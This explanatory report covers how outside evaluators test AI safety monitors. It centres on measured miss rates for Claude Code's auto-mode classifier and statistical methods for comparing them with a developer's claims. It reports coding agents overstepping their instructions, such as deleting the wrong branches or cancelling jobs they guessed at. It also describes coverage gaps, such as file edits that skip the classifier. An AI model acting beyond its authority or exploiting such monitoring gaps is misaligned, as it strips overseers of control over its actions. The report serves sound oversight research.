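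OpenAI's coverage estimate supports Apollo on the last point, since producing it required access to internal code. The argument is weaker for a monitor's response to new attacks. Apollo's pilot on Claude Code's auto mode led to a fix that also worked on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. A test like that mainly requires a working monitor and good attacks.

CNA notes that companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable because an evaluator who works with several developers in one year will remember what they saw, even if they leave the laptop behind. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

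These risks can justify escorts, company devices and waiting periods before an evaluator joins a competitor. They are a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attacks in a test or the share of traffic that reaches a monitor. Those figures would help a rival very little, and a reader can't interpret a catch rate without them. A few details, such as exactly which traffic goes unmonitored, could help an attacker and should stay private until the developer has fixed the weakness.

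### Payment, publication and the dismissals

An evaluator who depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to evaluate monitoring systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and waiting periods.

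Goodfire is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work could be just as useful, but a result meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers is a weak outside check.

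Evaluators can depend on OpenAI for access as well as money, and even a well-funded evaluator may soften a report so that OpenAI invites it back. Published terms help readers judge this risk. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its findings, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

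Apollo can use something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against mistaken rumours. But if an engineer mentions a service that bypasses the monitor, Apollo may need to inspect that service's code to verify the claim, and the agreed scope might not include that code.

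Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, and will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious restriction in a test of internal monitoring, because the agents that most need watching may run on those models.

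The evaluator and developer could avoid much of this by agreeing, before a monitor is tested, which details the developer may not redact. At a minimum, these would include the number of independent attacks, the number caught, the stage at which the evaluator counted them, the false-positive rate and the dates of the test. The attacks themselves and the monitor's prompt could stay confidential.

OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers has made disclosure more sensitive. Mowshowitz writes that all three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. He says they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

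The researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI says publicly that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

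These accounts don't show whether the dismissals were fair. Mowshowitz suggests the dismissals could discourage other employees from sharing information with outside evaluators. If so, an embedded evaluator would learn less from staff than the written terms allow and would have to rely more on test attacks and records.

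## Comparing the outside result with the developer's figure

An outside evaluator's miss rate will rarely match the developer's exactly, and sometimes the two differ widely. In the most complete public example, from April 2026, the outside evaluator's rate was nearly five times the developer's published rate.

### An 81 percent miss rate against a published 17

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the blocking monitor in Claude Code's auto mode using an ordinary customer's access. Their main set of runs cost $16.09 and took about six hours. A blocking monitor suits this kind of test because the evaluator can see which actions it stops.

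They wrote 128 prompts for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. Each task had 32 prompts, which combined four levels of vagueness, four ways of identifying the target and two levels of risk. The prompts ranged from an explicit request to cancel one named job to a vague remark that some old jobs "could use attention".

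The ground truth came from a fixed rule that the agent was allowed to change only items whose ticket number, owner and environment matched the request. Ji and colleagues made some forbidden items very similar to permitted ones, for example by giving two jobs almost the same name.

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once on each prompt in an isolated container, and it attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged each action against the rule. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. They calculated that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0 to 79.6 percent. This understates the possible error, because the same 12 percent disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Even if 30 of the misses were really safe actions, the miss rate would still be 76 percent.

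| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 93 actions the classifier never evaluated | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| 160 actions the classifier evaluated | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |

The 95 percent interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8 to 87.4 percent. Ji and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole prompts to account for the similarity between actions from the same prompt. But all the prompts came from four task templates, so the interval doesn't cover the uncertainty about other kinds of tasks.

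The 93 actions in the middle row, 36.8 percent of the total, were file edits inside the project directory, which auto mode exempts by design. The test environment probably made these edits unusually common, because it kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project directory, and agents edited those lists when they couldn't find the usual command. On a cluster that keeps its job list elsewhere, editing a project file wouldn't cancel any jobs. Ji and colleagues argue that real projects also store configuration and infrastructure settings in files, where an edit can do harm. The exemption therefore does leave a gap in coverage, though the 36.8 percent figure is specific to this test.

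The false-positive rate also depends partly on how the agent behaved. When auto mode blocked a command to restart services, the agent retried the restarts individually, and each new block counted as another false alarm. Restarts account for 13 of the 22 false alarms.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same prompts with permission checks switched off. The agent completed 29.7 percent of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8 percent with it, a difference of only four prompts. Auto mode helped most with restarting services, but its false alarms stopped some legitimate work.

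### Why the two rates can both be right

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They call the 17 percent a rate on production traffic, which is slightly misleading because Anthropic specially selected the 52 harmful actions it is based on.

The classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, which helps explain why the test was so hard. Anthropic acknowledges that if a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In Ji and colleagues' test, whether a job was permitted could depend on who owned it, and the classifier might have had no way to find out. Many real overeager actions are easier to recognise. For example, a command that overwrites a shared code history looks dangerous whoever owns the code.

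Vague prompts don't seem to explain much of the gap. The miss rate was 80.8 percent for the most explicit prompts, 72.7 percent at the next level and 87.8 percent for the vaguest. Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from these differences because their test was too small to separate the effects of individual features.

Two of the four tasks also resemble Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block. In one example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. In the other, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job. In Ji and colleagues' versions, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe branch actions and 17 of 32 unsafe job actions. It would be hard to argue that these tasks are outside the monitor's purpose, though the 17 percent could still be accurate for the cases Anthropic collected.

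### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 128 prompts on a newer version. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites the study but distinguishes the study's scoring of auto mode's yes-or-no decisions from a test of whether agents can infer the limits of their authority. The first author's next benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), expanded the approach to 2,208 prompts but switched off confirmation of individual actions. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent overstepped its instructions in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. These figures describe what agents attempt, so they can't confirm or correct a monitor's miss rate.

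In August, Anthropic published a test on different cases. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89 percent) and missed 11 percent. Anthropic didn't say how many different commands it used, so the number of independent cases may be far below 1,053.

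There are now at least five published miss rates for auto mode:

| Who ran the test | Harmful cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | 91 unsafe actions that the classifier evaluated | 70.3% |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the monitor | 7% |

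Changes to the monitor may explain some of this variation. For example, Anthropic now gives the classifier the repository's current state before commands that could discard unsaved work, so a retest of the branch tasks might come out better. But the first three rates, all from tests published by April 2026, already range from 5.7 to 70.3 percent.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The outside tester and the developer need to use the same monitor version, threshold, definition of harm, pipeline stage and mix of cases. If any of these differs, the gap between their results could come from that difference.

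**The version** is easy to record but can be hard to keep fixed. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, froze Claude Code at version 2.1.206 for its original runs. Claude Opus 5, which came out later, didn't work with that version, so the researchers tested it on 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. For auto mode, fixing the version on the evaluator's computer may no longer be enough. According to the guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the classifier has run on a server by default since September 2026, so Anthropic may be able to change it without updating the user's machine. The evaluator would then need the developer's version record or a replay of past cases.

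**The threshold** includes any setting that makes the monitor stricter or more lenient. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode by default trusts only the working directory and the shared copies configured for the current code repository. It blocks uploads to a company's other repositories or cloud storage until someone adds them to the trusted list. An evaluator who keeps the defaults could therefore measure more false alarms, and perhaps more catches, than a company that has configured its own list.

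The definition of harm can change the result even when the model and the cases stay the same. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) had 23 models judge synthetic tool calls against a set of 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised every model's recall by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor, so an independent replication would be useful. If the evaluator's definition of harm is clearer or broader than the one in the monitor's prompt, some of the misses will be disagreements about the definition.

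In the auto mode comparison, the written definitions are fairly close. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. The bigger difference is how each side collected its cases. Ji and colleagues counted every action on an item outside the permitted set, whereas Anthropic's set included only actions that a person refused or that were flagged afterwards.

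Anthropic's 17 percent figure leaves out actions that skip the classifier, so the closer comparison is Ji and colleagues' 70.3 percent. Their 81.0 percent, which includes those actions, is more useful for someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode, because an unsafe file edit does the same damage whether or not the classifier evaluated it.

### The mix of cases

A monitor's overall recall can change a great deal without any change in the monitor. Suppose it catches 98 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones:

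| Share of easy cases | Calculation | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 | 90.4% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 60 | 67.6% |

A developer who used the first set and an evaluator who used the second would report results 22.8 points apart, although they had tested the same monitor and made no mistakes.

Reweighting removes this difference. The evaluator measures recall separately for each type of case, multiplies it by that type's share of the developer's set, and adds up the results. For example, if the monitor catches 49 of 50 easy cases and 30 of 50 hard ones, its overall recall is 79 percent. If 80 percent of the developer's cases were easy, the reweighted figure is 90.4 percent, so a published figure of 91 percent would look reasonable.

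A reweighted result can be very uncertain when a type with few cases gets a large weight, because reweighting doesn't add information. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which studies security rules written for Claude Code, compared a classifier with 180 human-checked labels, 60 from each of three groups. To represent the full collection, a label from the largest group had to count about 26 times as much as one from the smallest. One resulting recall figure was 67.2 percent, with an interval of 52.3 to 86.7 percent. An evaluator who knows the developer's mix in advance can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing more cases of the types that will get the most weight.

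To reweight their results, evaluators need the developer to disclose how it defined each type of case, with a few examples, and how many cases of each type it used. The developer should also publish how many of each type its monitor caught. Evaluators can then compare the two sets of results type by type, and may find differences that cancel out in the total. GovAI's five recommendations don't include this breakdown, and Anthropic hasn't published one for its 52 overeager actions. Even if it did, the numbers would be small, because Anthropic sorts its blocking rules into four groups and an even split would put only 13 actions in each.

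An evaluator can sometimes reach a conclusion without knowing the developer's mix, because the overall recall can't be higher than recall on the easiest type or lower than recall on the hardest. No mix of the easy and hard cases above could produce 99 percent. Ji and colleagues published enough detail to try this on auto mode. Leaving out the file edits that skipped the classifier, their counts give these miss rates:

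| Task | Unsafe actions evaluated | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Deleting stored files | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 (75%) |

Giving each task equal weight raises the miss rate only from 70.3 to 71.3 percent. Even a set of only job cancellations would have a miss rate of 50 percent. The rate for service restarts could be much lower than 75 percent, since it is based on four actions, but restarts alone would be an odd basis for comparison. The proportions of the four tasks therefore can't explain the gap with Anthropic's 17 percent. The unsafe actions within each task must have been harder to recognise than Anthropic's, or some other condition must have differed.

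Reweighting to match a developer's test set also doesn't show how the monitor would perform in live use. That would require knowing what share of real harmful actions each type makes up. A developer could roughly estimate the share for overeager actions from its incident records, but it has no comparable record for deliberate sabotage.

### Testing a claimed rate

Once the conditions match, the evaluator can ask how surprising the outside result would be if the developer's claim were true. Suppose the developer claims 95 percent recall, and the monitor catches 52 of the evaluator's 60 independent cases. At 95 percent recall, the expected number of misses is 3, and the evaluator found 8. The binomial formula gives the probability of 8 or more:

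| Cases caught, of 60 | Probability of this result or a worse one if recall is 95% |
|---|---|
| 54 | 7.9% |
| 53 | 3.0% |
| 52 | 1.0% |

If the evaluator decided beforehand to reject the claim at any probability below 5 percent, 53 or fewer catches would be enough to reject it. The 1.0 percent is the probability that a monitor with 95 percent recall would produce a result this poor, not the probability that the developer's claim is true.

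The test can also fail to expose a false claim. With 60 cases, the evaluator will reject the claim of 95 percent recall about 82 percent of the time if true recall is 85 percent, but only about 39 percent of the time if it is 90 percent. A monitor with 90 percent recall has twice the claimed miss rate and would still usually pass, so the evaluator should publish these figures with the result.

Testing several claims at once makes it more likely that the evaluator will wrongly reject at least one true figure. If an evaluator checks a developer's figures for five types of harm separately, and each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a true figure, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is about 23 percent. The evaluator can reduce this by using a stricter limit for each check, such as 1 percent.

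These calculations treat the developer's claim as an exact number. That is fair if the developer promises a certain level of recall, but a measured rate is uncertain. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 actions. Suppose an evaluator ran 60 comparable actions on the same monitor and found 18 misses, or 30 percent. If Anthropic's rate were exact, the probability of 18 or more misses would be about 1 percent, and the evaluator might reject that rate.

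Fisher's exact test takes both samples into account, which together have 27 misses in 112 actions. If the monitor performs equally well on both sets, the misses should be split between them at random. The test gives about a 9 percent chance that a random split would put 9 or fewer of the 27 misses among Anthropic's 52 actions. Chance could therefore fairly easily explain the difference, which had looked like strong evidence against the published rate. The evaluator could run more cases, but Anthropic's 52 actions would still limit the precision of the comparison.

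### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The conditions match, and the difference could easily be chance | The test did not contradict the claim, with the size of error it could have detected |
| Inconsistent | The conditions match, and chance is an unlikely explanation | The claimed rate does not fit these cases, with the counts, interval and probability |
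| Not comparable | At least one condition differs, and reweighting cannot correct for it | The evaluator's own rate and the cases it covers, without a judgement on the developer's figure |
| Untested | The evaluator has no relevant cases, or the developer has published no figure to check | That nobody has checked this part, and what a check would require |

A "consistent" verdict is weaker than confirmation. Five catches out of five are consistent with a claimed recall of 95 percent, but also with a true recall of 60 percent. To publish that recall is at least 95 percent, the evaluator needs a result that supports that claim by itself, such as 59 catches in 59 independent cases.

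An "inconsistent" verdict doesn't show that the developer was dishonest. The developer may have tuned the monitor to its own cases without realising it, or one side may have mislabelled some cases. The evaluator should let the developer examine the misses before publication, but any corrections should follow the scoring rule the two sides agreed before the test.

One study can lead to different conclusions about different claims. Ji and colleagues' logs showed no classifier call for any of the 93 file edits, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of which actions skip the classifier. As they note, their miss rate is not comparable with the 17 percent figure. They did not test Anthropic's 5.7 percent miss rate for data theft, because none of their tasks involved stealing data.

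A developer might prefer a verdict of "not comparable" to a bad result, and it can get that verdict by withholding details of its own test. The evaluator should then name the missing details and publish the outside rate anyway. For example, if the developer refuses to say which types of case produced its 95 percent figure, the evaluator can report that the monitor caught 52 of 60 cases, describe those cases, and state that the developer did not provide the information needed for a comparison.
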